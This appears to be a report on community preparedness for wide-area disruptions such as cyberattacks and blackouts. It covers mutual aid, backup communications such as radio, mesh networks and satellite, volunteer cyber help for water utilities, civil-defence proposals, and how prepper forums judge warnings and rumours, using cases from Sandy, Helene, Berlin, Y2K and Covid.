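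The main difference was in communications. Much of New York still had power and internet access after Sandy, and a second team in London updated Occupy Sandy's websites overnight, New York time. In the mountains, many people first had to find one another on foot and trade news in person. A gift registry is of little use to a town that has no signal and no road open to delivery vans, at least in the first week.

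Most accounts of this work come from journalists and the groups themselves, so they are better evidence of what volunteers did than of how many people the volunteers missed. False rumours about federal aid made official help harder to deliver, but Asheville could still get help from undamaged cities a few hours away. If the disaster had also hit those cities, local volunteers would have had little to hand out once their own supplies ran low.

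### Why wide-area disruption is harder

Suppose a region has ten equal districts. Each needs 100 units of help if a disaster hits it, and can spare 20 units if it escapes. If the disaster hits h districts, the others can spare 20(10 − h) units between them, and the damaged districts need 100h. The share of the need that outside help can meet is therefore

20(10 − h) / 100h

up to a maximum of 100%.

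| Districts hit | Units available | Units needed | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| 3 | 140 | 300 | 47% |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 8 | 40 | 800 | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

If one district is damaged, it gets everything it needs, with 80 units left over. If five are damaged, they get only 20% of what they need, even if everyone in the other five is just as generous, because the need has grown fivefold and the help available has also fallen, though by less than half.

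After a cyberattack, people in undamaged districts may fear they are next and keep more for themselves, which could make the shortage worse. If each undamaged district spared 10 units instead of 20, five damaged districts would receive only 10% of what they needed.

Household stockpiles have the opposite effect. If people in every district had stored enough to halve their need, the same 100 units would cover 40% of the remaining need in the five damaged districts, or all of it in two. Preppers who store supplies and volunteers who share them are therefore more useful together than alone, although they often distrust each other's methods.

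The model leaves out sharing within a damaged district, which can help a lot when the thing shared doesn't run out. One generator can charge a whole street's phones, and a nurse can advise 20 families in a day. Water and insulin get used up, so in a long wide-area disruption, neighbours can make sure that they go to those who need them most but can't create more.

### Working without phones, forms, cards and fuel

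Most recent groups have relied on systems that a cyberattack could disable. Occupy Sandy had to manage without some of them in areas with no power, where volunteers used poster boards, sticky notes, flyers and signs that pointed to the nearest distribution site. When petrol ran short after the storm, a mapping specialist and high-school students made an online map of filling stations that had run out of fuel or power, but drivers needed a working phone or computer to see it.

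A group that prepares in advance can replace each of these systems with something slower.

| Step | What it usually depends on | What to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering members | Phones and group chats | A fixed place and time to meet if phones fail, and a printed list of names and addresses |
| Finding needs | Hotlines and online forms | Paper forms, a street map divided between pairs of volunteers, and a list of people who have agreed to early visits |
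| Matching | Shared spreadsheets | One card per request, on a board with columns for new, taken and done |
| Getting goods | Card payments and online registries | A small cash fund, some shared supplies and a written agreement with a local shop to pay later |
| Delivering | Road fuel and phone navigation | Walking routes, bicycles, handcarts and paper maps |
| Correcting mistakes | Calls and messages | A daily meeting, and a delivery slip that the recipient can sign or correct |

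Radio and mesh networks, which pass messages directly between devices, could connect hubs. But a group should first make sure each hub can work alone for several days.

Going door to door takes a lot of people. If each visit takes ten minutes, including the walk, a pair of volunteers can visit 24 homes in four hours. Ten pairs working four hours a day would need ten days to reach 2,400 homes, which is too slow for someone whose oxygen machine has stopped, so the list of homes to visit first matters most. Because the list contains sensitive information, the group should include only people who have agreed to be on it and keep it locked away. The group should also update it at least once a year.

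In an epidemic, a crowded church hall could spread the disease. Covid-19 groups were able to avoid this by organising online. If a pandemic coincided with a communications failure, groups would need to meet outdoors, in small numbers and with good masks. A practice evening with phones switched off would cost almost nothing and show which parts of a group's plan still depended on phones.

### How far social ties help

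Sociologist Eric Klinenberg's study of the 1995 Chicago heat wave, which killed 739 people, is the best-known evidence that social ties save lives. Visible Network Labs' *A Call for Social Resiliency 10 Years After Hurricane Sandy* (2022) summarises his finding that death rates were lower in neighbourhoods with busy streets and active community groups. Klinenberg compared two adjacent areas that both had many poor and older residents living alone. The death rate was about ten times higher in the one with emptier streets and fewer shops. This makes poverty a less likely explanation, but the comparison rests on only 19 deaths in one area and three in the other.

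The evidence from Sandy is harder to interpret. Purdue University (2018) reported that the communities that recovered faster had stronger social connections beforehand, but they also had more money, which can help families rebuild sooner whether or not they know their neighbours. ioby, an organisation that supports neighbourhood projects, cites figures showing that seven in ten residents got help from neighbours after Sandy, compared with about half who got help from government. Those figures don't measure how much the help was worth, so a neighbour charging a phone would count the same as the government paying two months' rent.

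Social ties very probably help in the first days of a disaster, for example when a neighbor notices that an older man hasn't opened his curtains. There is less evidence that they speed up rebuilding, which depends heavily on money, permits and skilled workers.

Relying on social ties can also leave people out. Someone who has just moved in, speaks another language or has quarrelled with the street's organiser may never hear about the group. One British organiser thought that in a less well-connected area, her group could not have managed without outside funding. If governments rely on volunteers everywhere, places where people have spare time, cars and professional skills will get the best service, and poorer places may get the worst. Knocking on every door reduces the number of people missed, and funding groups in poorer areas before a disaster reduces the gap between areas.

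Critics also worry that successful volunteers give governments an excuse to do less, and Occupy Sandy's experience offers some support for this. On Christmas Eve, eight weeks after the storm, FEMA staff phoned the group about an older woman without heat or power whom they could not help. Five volunteers got her heating working, but a federal agency should not have had to depend on volunteers being available that night.

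Volunteer aid was too small to hide a failed government response to a disaster as large as Sandy. Occupy Sandy raised $1.38 million, about 0.007% of the $19 billion in damage that the mayor estimated for New York City alone. FEMA sped up rental assistance for 44,000 households, which no volunteer group could have afforded. Volunteers also saw which buildings officials had not visited and could report this publicly.

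The excuse becomes more dangerous when officials write it into their plans. A city that counts on 60,000 volunteers in the first month might have 40 left by the following summer, and in a wide-area disruption many of the 60,000 would be looking after their own families. Officials should plan to meet essential needs without volunteers. They should also offer supplies, information and insurance to the groups that do form, without trying to run them.

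## Keeping in contact and restoring systems when networks fail

Most mutual-aid groups rely on phones to find out who needs help, and how long phone service lasts in a power cut depends heavily on the operator. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025) reports that when Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, the Portuguese operator MEO kept large parts of its network running on batteries, while more than 90% of customers of its competitor Digi had no service for over a day.

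The core of the internet did much better. The Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* describes traffic settling at levels normal for the middle of the night, while the region's routers and data centres ran largely on generators and batteries. Many people had lost their connection to a network that still worked, and anyone with a battery and another way to connect could use it. After a cyberattack the core might fail too, and people would need methods that work without it.

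### Four ways to pass on a message

| | Range | Capacity | Power | Training | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur radio | A few km by handheld, tens of km or more through a repeater, hundreds or more on shortwave | One speaker at a time on each frequency | Rechargeable or car battery | An exam and regular practice | Licence to transmit |
| Low-power mesh | Often a few km between devices, far more between hilltops | Short texts, from dozens to a few hundred an hour | Small battery, with solar for relays | Little for users, more for whoever plans the network | Caps on power and, in Europe, airtime |
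| Satellite | Almost anywhere with open sky | Broadband from a dish, mainly texts from a phone | Tens of watts for a dish | Little | National approval and usually a subscription |
| Staffed meeting point | Walking distance | Depends on staff, though a noticeboard serves everyone who passes | None for paper, a generator for heat and charging | A short briefing | Permission to use the building, safety and privacy rules |

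Amateur radio operators, or hams, talk on frequencies that governments set aside for them. A repeater is a station on high ground that picks up a weak signal and retransmits it at higher power. If each message takes 30 seconds, one frequency can carry at most 120 an hour, and fewer when operators repeat names and addresses. The exam for an entry-level American licence has 35 multiple-choice questions. US rules forbid hams to hide the meaning of what they send, so a group can't keep a list of patients confidential if it reads the list out over amateur radio.

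A backup radio is of little use to a prepper who has never practised with it. During the Iberian blackout, Spanish ambulance crews were often unfamiliar with the older VHF radios that some services kept. Firefighters in Black Mountain, North Carolina, now practise with theirs after Hurricane Helene knocked out the main radio network for emergency crews in 2024. Public Radio East's *Hurricane Helene took down first responders' primary radio network* (2025) describes a volunteer firefighter testing a VHF radio by calling the fire chief from 15 feet away.

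A satellite dish can connect a building to ground stations far outside the disaster area. Starlink's *Progress 2025* says the company's service worked throughout the Iberian blackout because satellites passed traffic to ground stations elsewhere in Europe, though customers had to find their own power. Some satellites can also exchange texts with ordinary phones. They use a mobile operator's frequencies and connect to its network like a roaming partner, so the service needs both an agreement with an operator and a regulator's permission (Starlink, 2025). US regulators gave the service special permission after Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the Los Angeles wildfires.

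Attackers can target satellite companies too. In February 2022 a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other parts of Europe, so a town should not make a satellite link its only backup.

### How many messages a mesh can carry

In a mesh network, small radios pass messages to one another, so a text can travel much further than any one device could send. Many preppers use Meshtastic, free software for cheap radios that usually connect to a phone. Ordinary users don't need a licence. According to Meshtastic's *Radio Settings*, the power limit is 1 watt in North America and about half a watt on the most popular European band, where a device may transmit only 10% of the time.

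The number of messages that a shared channel can carry in an hour is

N = 3,600 × u × r / 8b

where u is the usable share of airtime, r the data rate in bits per second and b the message length in bytes. At 1 kilobit per second, a 200-byte message takes 1.6 seconds. If a tenth of airtime is usable, the channel has 360 seconds an hour and carries 225 messages.

Meshtastic's default setting has a theoretical maximum speed of 1.07 kilobits per second, so the assumed speed is about right. A 200-byte message also fits within the 239-byte limit given in Meshtastic's *Mesh Broadcast Algorithm*. But each message also carries a 16-byte header and starts with a signal that lets other radios synchronise. These additions raise the sending time to about 1.9 seconds and cut the total to around 190 messages an hour.

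Relaying makes a much bigger difference. A radio that receives a message repeats it unless it hears another radio do so first. If the sender and three relays each transmit a message once within the same area, the channel carries only about 48 different messages an hour. Failed messages reduce this further because the sender may try a group message up to three times and a direct one up to five.

The assumption about airtime is harder to check because Europe's 10% rule limits each device, not the whole channel. *Dual-Radio BLE-LoRa Hierarchical Mesh for Infrastructure-Free Emergency Communication* (2026) uses a standard result for radios that transmit at random, under which a channel can usefully carry traffic for at most 18.4% of its airtime. Meshtastic devices listen before they transmit, which should help, but two devices that can't detect each other may still transmit at the same time.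 A tenth of the airtime is therefore a sensible allowance for a well-run mesh.

The mesh network around Wellington, New Zealand, was overloaded in 2024 even without a disaster. TheBentern, in *Is LongFast Holding Your Mesh Back?*, quotes its organisers, who had over 150 active devices on the default setting. Transmissions filled more than 65% of airtime at busy sites, mostly with automatic updates about devices and their locations, and text messages became extremely unreliable.

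The organisers moved everyone to a setting about ten times faster, and messages began to arrive reliably. The faster setting tolerates 10 decibels less signal loss, which in open air cuts the maximum distance to roughly a third. Wellington's longest link still covers 254 km, but it connects two high sites, and a handheld device behind a tower block would have a far shorter range. The developers suggest considering a faster setting for networks with more than about 60 devices. All members have to switch, so a group should agree on the change before an emergency.

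Power is less of a problem. *Dual-Radio BLE-LoRa Hierarchical Mesh for Infrastructure-Free Emergency Communication* estimates that a small 500 milliamp-hour battery would run a Meshtastic device for 1.6 days. That figure is calculated rather than field-tested, but the 60 watt-hours in an ordinary family's power banks could recharge such a battery more than 20 times.

At 48 messages an hour, collecting one message from each of 2,400 homes would take 50 hours. A mutual-aid group would do better to collect requests on paper and send one summary for every 100 homes, such as how many need water on each street. Sending those 24 summaries could take half an hour. People could use the mesh to connect meeting points and put off private chat.

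### What got through after Helene and Melissa

Amateur radio operators passed more than 100 weather reports to forecasters in 25 hours as Hurricane Helene approached Florida in September 2024, according to ARRL's *Ham Radio Serving Southeast US Recovery Efforts*. The forecasters used the reports to make decisions, which is unusually good evidence that the messages were delivered. However, ARRL is the American amateur operators' own association, and the reports came before the worst flooding in the mountains.

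It is less certain what happened to messages afterwards. A-B Tech's *Radio Active* describes three main repeaters in western North Carolina carrying requests for medicine, questions about missing relatives and news of supplies and closed roads, but gives no totals. Many of the first messages came from people outside the area asking about relatives, and the hosts of HamRadioNow's *The Ad Hoc Helene Nets* (2024) suspected that nobody could deliver them. Even a clear radio message is of little use to a worried family if the last few miles of road are gone and nobody can deliver it on foot.

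Different methods can support each other, as they did at the home of Thomas Witherspoon, an amateur radio operator in Swannanoa. Witherspoon had solar panels, a large battery and satellite internet when Helene cut off the surrounding area. DCReport describes neighbours using the house as an internet café for weeks. After a neighbourhood meeting, Witherspoon also contacted the repeater on Mount Mitchell by radio. Few households can afford all that equipment, but one that has it and is willing to share is enough for a street.

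Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, produced the largest count of messages. Starlink reports that phones in areas without mobile service sent and received over 1.1 million texts by satellite in the first month. At 225 messages an hour, a single mesh channel would have needed almost seven months to carry that many. The company's count measures use but doesn't show how many texts concerned urgent needs.

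Most other figures from Jamaica measure equipment. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, sent nearly 1,000 donated satellite kits to the Caribbean, but that number does not measure how many people got a message through. TSF's *Response to Hurricane Melissa* (2025) records four coordination centres back online by 12 November, a more useful figure because relief workers were using them. SAWSO's *Life After the Storm* describes 20 units shared among six communities. The unit at Cave Mountain arrived two weeks after the storm, and the pastor charged it in the sun each morning. At night, people filled the church grounds to contact their relatives.

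Those two weeks matter because the mobile operator Digicel had restored only 57% of its network around the time the Cave Mountain unit arrived, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). Residents could have started using a noticeboard at the church immediately, while a working satellite kit in a warehouse would not have helped them on the first day.

### Meeting points in the Berlin blackout

On 3 January 2026, attackers damaged a cable bridge in south-west Berlin, cutting power to about 45,000 customers in winter weather. Stromnetz Berlin, which runs the grid, reports in *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) that it restored power within 100 hours. Bock, Dittmer and Windsheimer-Kolla (2026), in *Civil society action and operational disaster management*, give a longer outage of over four and a half days. The attack was physical, but residents faced some of the problems that a cyberattack on the grid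 would cause.

Bezirksamt Steglitz-Zehlendorf's *Bericht Nachbereitung Krisenbewältigung Stromausfall Januar 2026* (2026) lists the heated rooms that the local authority and other organisations opened during the January 2026 power cut. Staff in such rooms can also hand out official news, record requests and send for help. A list of rooms can't show how many residents came or got what they asked for.

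Bock and colleagues did fieldwork in the area during the outage and classified the help using a well-known scheme from disaster sociology, which separates organisations by whether their structure and their tasks are new. A church that opens its hall as a warm room keeps its structure and takes on a new task, while neighbours who form a group that morning have to create both a structure and tasks. Churches, libraries and sports clubs make good meeting points because they already have keys, toilets and somebody in charge.

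Berlin also plans staffed emergency points called *Katastrophenschutz-Leuchttürme*, or civil-protection lighthouses. In January a member of the city's parliament asked what had happened to these points, and to the sirens, since an earlier blackout in September. The city government replied in *Blackout Berlin* (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, 2026). Residents need to know where their nearest point is before the phones fail, because they can't look it up afterwards.

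Staff time limits how many people a meeting point can help. If two volunteers work separately and spend three minutes with each visitor, they can see 40 people an hour. A large board with the latest news, the time of the next update and the nearest source of water would answer most visitors' questions and leave the volunteers free for urgent cases.

### Volunteers for American water utilities

Contacting a waterworks is useful only if somebody there can fix the problem. About 91% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people, and most of these have no security staff. In late July 2026 intruders hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and roughly a dozen states later reported similar activity. AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) adds that nine Michigan systems came under attack but kept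 operating safely. A small utility may need help to follow CISA's advice to take exposed systems down (DiMolfetta, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026).

DEF CON Franklin, a project of the DEF CON hacker conference and the University of Chicago, recruits volunteers to help the water sector. When co-founder Jake Braun first asked for volunteers, so many people responded that he shut the website after collecting 350 names, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*. A nine-month pilot followed in Indiana, Oregon, Utah and Vermont. By August 2026 the project had recruited nearly 450 experts and was working in seven states, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026).

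*First water utilities take volunteer cyber help*, from the Harris School of Public Policy, describes how the project matches each volunteer to a utility by skill and availability. Volunteers work only where a utility has accepted their help, and have no power to enter a plant or give orders. Much of the work is basic. Scientific American mentions listing every device on the network and requiring more than a password to log in. Volunteers also write plans for responding to an attack, which staff can follow when no volunteer is available.

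SiliconANGLE reports that this work made individual plants more secure, but also showed the limits of volunteer labour. There are about 100 small community systems for every volunteer. If each volunteer helped one utility at a time and spent nine months on each, reaching them all would take about 76 years. Nobody can yet say how many attacks the volunteers have prevented.

Franklin therefore began paying security companies in August to monitor small utilities, which get the service free. Five companies watch for signs of an attack and pass warnings to a new Water Watch Center run by the National Rural Water Association. A utility that receives a warning can fix the fault or ask for a volunteer. Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group warned that the service would help only if it could monitor the equipment that runs the plant as well as the office computers.

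Some utilities have too few staff to use even free help. Franklin's staff met one utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. "We can send them alerts all day," Braun told Cybersecurity Dive, but there was nobody to act on them. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reaches a similar conclusion from another pilot and recommends hands-on assistance. Braun thinks the federal government will eventually have to pay.

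### Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit

Estonia includes volunteers in its national defence. Its Cyber Defence Unit, founded in 2011, is part of the Estonian Defence League, a voluntary force that the law recognises as a public body. The League has about 18,000 members, according to its *General info*, and the cyber unit is a small part of it. The unit works across the country under the League's commander, and some members take part from abroad.

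Applicants to the League need recommendations from existing members, which makes it harder for a stranger to join under a false name and gives a utility more reason to trust the volunteers who arrive. The unit also costs little. Schneier, in *Estonia's Volunteer Cyber Militia*, cites a state budget of about €150,000 a year plus five salaries, though these figures are several years old. Volunteers ran a website that exposed Russian propaganda and trained to respond to attacks on hospitals and banks, among other tasks.

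Volunteers may be unavailable even when the chain of command is clear. Kaska, Osula and Stinissen (2013), in *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League*, treat the unit as a supplement to other defences and discuss its members' availability. The best volunteers often have security jobs, and their employers may want them on the same day as the government. Kaska and colleagues also consider whether members could count as combatants in an international war. An American volunteer doing routine work at home, such as updating passwords, is unlikely to face that risk.

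A company can also be in serious trouble when the country is not and the government has not yet declared an emergency. Koppelmann (2022), in *Estonian Defence League's Cyber Defence Unit Enhancing Vital Service Providers' Cyber Security*, studied what the unit could do for essential services in that period. A company would want an agreement already in place, because its lawyers are unlikely to write one quickly during a crisis.

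The Estonian model is stronger on trust and authority, while the American one can grow faster because its recruits have to meet fewer requirements. Neither has a published record of restoring a large utility after an attack, so both are better evidence for prevention and support than for recovery.

### What preppers can do for a damaged utility

A prepper with a generator and a good knowledge of home computers can't restore a compromised waterworks. Entering its systems without permission is a crime in the United States and many other countries, even if the motive is good. Someone who doesn't know how a plant's pumps, valves and chemical treatment interact could burst a main or make the water unsafe. Restarting a machine before engineers have checked it could also destroy evidence or let the intruder back in.

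Preppers can still save the engineers time. They can deliver printed notices, staff a meeting point, drive spare parts, bring meals to operators on long shifts and check on customers who have asked for early visits. Licensed amateur radio operators could carry messages between a treatment works and its pumping stations if the utility has agreed to this and tested the link. In Braun's example, taking over the Fourth of July parade would also help water security, because it would free half the workforce.

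These jobs need an invitation and a named contact. Fifty uninvited volunteers at the gate would give two employees another problem to manage.

### Proposals to revive civil defence

Civil defence means organising civilians to protect themselves and one another in a war or other major emergency. American emergency management grew out of it, but Domestic Preparedness' *A Sixth Framework?* argues that civil defence ideas and plans have since almost disappeared. Fear of AI has revived interest in them. In February 2026, former officials told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* that a major AI-enabled cyberattack was coming and that companies and agencies had to rethink their defences.

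In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired US Army officer George Franco argues that communities must be able to help themselves when a disruption affects a wide area. Franco's proposals include first-aid and search training for community groups, local stockpiles, public information, and incentives for home batteries, solar panels and generators.

Franco also recommends the military habit of arranging a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency method for every essential task. For communications, a neighbourhood could use phones first, then satellite, then a mesh network, then a noticeboard. This is cheap and can be tested in an evening. Subsidies for home batteries would cost far more and would mostly help homeowners, unless the government required or encouraged them to share power as Witherspoon did.

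Other proposals address war in general. Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience* calls for all of society to take part in defense, citing threats from China, Russia and Iran. South Korea already has a Civil Defense Corps, mostly men who have finished compulsory military service. GZERO Media's *The rise of the citizen soldier* reports that the corps resumed nationwide exercises in 2023 and added cyberattacks to the scenarios. The United States has no similar pool of recent conscripts, so it would have to persuade people to join.

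Berlin's expert commission (Expertenkommission) wants the city to prepare for events that affect several districts and last ten days. Officials can check a meeting point against that standard. If its generator burns a litre of fuel an hour and runs for 12 hours a day, the meeting point needs 120 litres, and somebody has to store the fuel safely or arrange deliveries that don't depend on electric pumps. The meeting point also needs enough staff for ten days, including people whose own homes are cold.

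### What training and liability cover would change

Official training would help most where agencies distrust volunteers they don't know. FEMA already supports Community Emergency Response Teams, whose members learn first aid, fire safety and simple search and rescue. Officials can see from a certificate what a volunteer has studied, and shared exercises let both sides find out whether they can work together. An extra module could cover passing radio messages, running a noticeboard and recording requests, but it would not qualify anyone to operate a utility's controls.

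Liability cover means legal or financial protection if a volunteer causes harm. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects volunteers for nonprofits and government bodies from many claims over ordinary carelessness, but not gross negligence, and it does not protect the organisation. Members of an informal mutual-aid group may not know whether the Act covers them. Franco's proposal does not address liability, although fear of a lawsuit could keep a church from opening its hall.

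A 2017 Michigan law set up a Cyber Civilian Corps of computer-security volunteers, who agree to background checks and confidentiality. The law limits their liability while they work on an official deployment. These terms make it easier for a utility to accept help, but volunteers still need the utility's permission, and the law does not protect a volunteer who acts alone.

If a helper floods a basement and the law protects volunteers from claims, the householder may have to pay for the repairs. State-funded insurance would be fairer than immunity alone because it could protect the helper and compensate the householder. The state could also limit cover to trained people doing agreed jobs, which would give volunteers a good reason to register before an attack.

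## How preparedness communities judge warnings and rumours

Volunteers who register before an attack and households that store water before a shortage have to take a danger seriously while most people are ignoring it. Preppers and pandemic stockpilers encourage this in the forums where they exchange warnings. But they also pass on many rumours there, and a member who acted on every one would soon run out of money.

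### From the first report to the later review

A warning often starts when somebody posts a dull document on a forum, such as a hospital notice or a regulator's announcement. Volunteers reading this material can spot dangers that journalists have neglected. Pandemic forums, for example, search local news for clusters of unexplained illness, which few newsrooms pay anyone to do. A forum that mostly repeats television news adds much less, and most of the preppers Mills interviewed worried about the disasters then in the headlines.

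When members discuss a warning, some know things that reporters don't. A nurse can describe how full a ward is, and an electricity worker can explain that transformers often catch fire without anyone attacking them. But many members use invented names, so readers can't easily tell the electricity worker from someone who has only watched a video about transformers. Distrusting officials is useful when they are wrong, but a member who treats every denial as proof of a cover-up can't learn from them that a rumour is false.

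Some members then buy supplies. If they buy early, they avoid the rush and leave more for people who shop later. Many preppers also test what they buy. A family that spends a weekend with the mains switched off will learn whether its stove works and how much water it uses. Forecasts don't get tested like this, because a person can follow warnings for ten years without experiencing any of the predicted disasters. Someone who gives good advice about stoves may therefore be a poor judge of whether a blackout is coming.

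The weakest step in judging a warning is usually the review afterwards. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, members may decide that it nearly did, or that officials postponed it. Near misses do occur, but a claim of one is believable only if there is evidence, such as a fault that engineers found and repaired. Members who don't require such evidence can count any failed prediction as a success.

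### Why a forum can be useful when most of its alarms are false

Suppose a forum discusses 100 possible threats, of which 2 are real. It raises the alarm about 90% of the real threats and 30% of the others. On average, that makes 1.8 correct alarms and 29.4 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is right is

1.8 / (1.8 + 29.4) = 5.8%

In an example with invented numbers, a preparedness forum notices nearly every real threat, yet about 94% of its alarms are false because false threats far outnumber real ones. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for a real forum.

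An alarm from the forum is still informative, because it raises the chance that a threat is real from 2% to 5.8%. A threat that the forum dismisses has only a 0.3% chance of being real. Under the cost-loss rule, whether a household should act depends on what the action costs.

| Response | Cost per alarm | Saving if the threat is real | Average saving per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy some water and batteries | £20 | £1,000 | £58 |
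| Leave home for a month | £3,000 | £20,000 | £1,154 |

The water and batteries are worth buying, but leaving home would, on average, cost more than twice what it saved. The difference grows with repeated alarms. A family that bought water for the first alarm still has it for the second, but pays £3,000 every time it leaves home.

The family should look for a second opinion before doing anything expensive. Suppose an independent checker confirms 80% of the forum's real alarms and 10% of its false ones. A confirmed alarm then has a 33% chance of being right, and leaving home is now worth £6,575 on average. The checker has to use evidence the forum didn't use, because three forums repeating the same news article amount to one source.

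Forums could improve most by raising fewer false alarms. Even if this forum caught every real threat, only 6.4% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 30% to 5% instead would raise that share to 27%.

Short records can also mislead. If 5.8% of the forum's alarms are true, the chance that ten in a row are all false is about 55%. A run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the forum is useless, and even one spectacular success is too little evidence to call it reliable.

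### Y2K and the meaning of a quiet night

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the date as 1900. Engineers had known about this fault, called Y2K, for years, and by the late 1990s it was the main concern of many preppers. In *Time Bomb 2000* (1998), the software engineer Ed Yourdon and his daughter Jennifer asked readers to imagine failures lasting a few days, a month, a year and a decade. Gary North, a historian who sold a newsletter, warned on his website that most of the world's mainframe computers would shut down or produce bad data. The American Red Cross gave calmer advice in 1999, telling households to store enough for several days to a week.

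Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, about $100 billion in the United States by the Commerce Department's estimate. On the night, the power stayed on and the banks kept their records. Some systems did fail. The Pentagon temporarily could not process information from some spy satellites, and a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

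People still disagree about why Y2K caused so little disruption. The US Senate's Y2K committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. The economist John Quiggin was more sceptical, noting that countries and small organisations that had spent little on repairs also had few failures. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that all the repairs were unnecessary. Those countries relied less on old computers and could use software that its makers had already corrected, and small businesses could often fix faults after they appeared.

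The night of the rollover to 2000 would probably have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small, so we can't infer from it which explanation is right. Test records are better evidence. Before 2000, engineers set computers' clocks forward, saw programs fail and corrected them, so the repairs prevented at least some real failures. How far those failures would have spread is much less certain.

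The quiet night is evidence against North's prediction that the repairs would come too late, but not against the warnings that engineers gave in order to get the repairs done. People who acted on these warnings also took very different risks. A family that followed the Red Cross's advice could eat its stored food in January, but someone who had given up a job and moved to a remote farm could not easily reverse those decisions.

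### Covid-19 on pandemic, prepper and rationalist forums

FluTrackers opened its thread on the new pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, the day the city's health authority sent urgent notices to hospitals. The dated posts show that its volunteers noticed the illness very early, when most of the world had not heard of it, though they were collecting reports rather than predicting a pandemic.

Prepper sites were giving advice about the virus by late January. On 27 January Matthew Barnett argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good they can, that the outbreak could become a severe pandemic. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency three days later. Anyone who bought food and a few masks at that point did so more than a month before the worst shortages in Britain and America.

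LessWrong, a forum for self-described rationalists who try to reason carefully about uncertainty, later became well known for its early response. Two of its best-known posts came after a clear official warning. On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told Americans to expect possibly severe disruption to everyday life. Two days later, Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, which urged readers to prepare even if it felt embarrassing. A LessWrong thread asking for practical advice opened the next day. Members had discussed the virus earlier, but in late February their main contribution was to persuade one another to act on information that was already public.

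Preparedness communities' distrust of officials was sometimes justified. On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general told people to stop buying masks and said they did not protect the general public. The CDC recommended face coverings on 3 April. Forum members who reasoned that a filter should reduce the number of particles a person inhales were right several weeks before the CDC changed its advice, although the surgeon general was also right to worry about shortages in hospitals.

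Other advice turned out worse. One popular suggestion in the LessWrong thread was to cover door handles and other often-touched surfaces with copper tape, because viruses survive for less time on copper. Later research found that people rarely caught Covid-19 from surfaces. The tape was cheap and did little harm, so it was a reasonable precaution when nobody knew how the virus spread.

It is hard to judge how reliable these communities' pandemic warnings are overall. Pandemic forums also worried about H5N1 bird flu in the 2000s, and preppers about Ebola in 2014, and neither caused a pandemic. People also tend to remember the posts that proved right. A fair test would take a random sample of warnings from before 2020, including forgotten ones, and count how many came true.

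People did not need to be certain of a pandemic to prepare for one. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in April 2020 that many journalists and officials had failed more at deciding what to do about an uncertain danger than at predicting it. Buying food in February would have made sense even if the chance of a terrible pandemic had been only 10%.

### How a plan for military bases became a 90-day blackout

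On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched FORTRESS, a programme to keep the armed forces supplied and working during a major war. Phillips (2026) reported in *Inside the Pentagon's doomsday plan to keep America fighting* (Fox News, 25 October) that major bases in the continental United States would have to keep essential operations running for at least 90 days without outside electricity, water, fuel or communications.

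The figure's source is slightly unclear. Cook (2026), in *What is FORTRESS?*, attributes a three-month requirement to Hegseth's memo, but Platt (2026), in *Nov. 17 blackout rumor, fact-checked*, notes that the public memo doesn't contain the number. Phillips had seen other documents, so the figure probably comes from them. Either way, it was a standard for bases rather than a forecast for homes.

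That distinction had disappeared a day after the Fox report. On 26 October the Substack user MeganMykal44 (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had announced it was "preparing for rolling 90 day blackouts". The post got only 67 likes, so it may not have started the larger rumour, but it shows how quickly a reader could change the meaning.

St. Clair (2026) made a more careful inference in *Your window to prepare, even with the basics, is closing*, a post on X that a user copied to the conservative forum Free Republic. The post treated the 90-day standard as the strongest sign yet that a crisis was coming. St. Clair, who mentions a career in US intelligence, predicted that over the following weeks governments would raise their advice from three days of supplies to a week, and later to months. A week after the post, the European Commission still recommended 72 hours.

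St. Clair's argument has a real basis, since governments sometimes know about dangers they haven't announced. But they also prepare for wars they think unlikely, and Hegseth described FORTRESS as insurance. Cook cites a senior defence official who said parts of the programme could take years, and an army that expected a blackout in three weeks would have bought diesel instead.

The date came from a test of the Emergency Alert System, which the Federal Communications Commission had announced on 16 September and scheduled for 17 November. The announcement came two weeks before Hegseth launched FORTRESS and about two months before the failures that supposedly explained the test. Federal rules require a national test at least every three years. James (2026), in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today’s Emergency Alert Test*, explains that this one would interrupt television and radio for about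 a minute but not reach mobile phones. Officials had set 3 December as a reserve date in case of a real emergency.

The failures at Microsoft, the FAA and several banks then made the story seem more plausible. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) describes posts that treated these separate failures as parts of one attack. On 16 November, CNN added to the tension by reporting intelligence about a possible Iranian plot to use a radioactive "dirty bomb" or chemical weapon in Washington.

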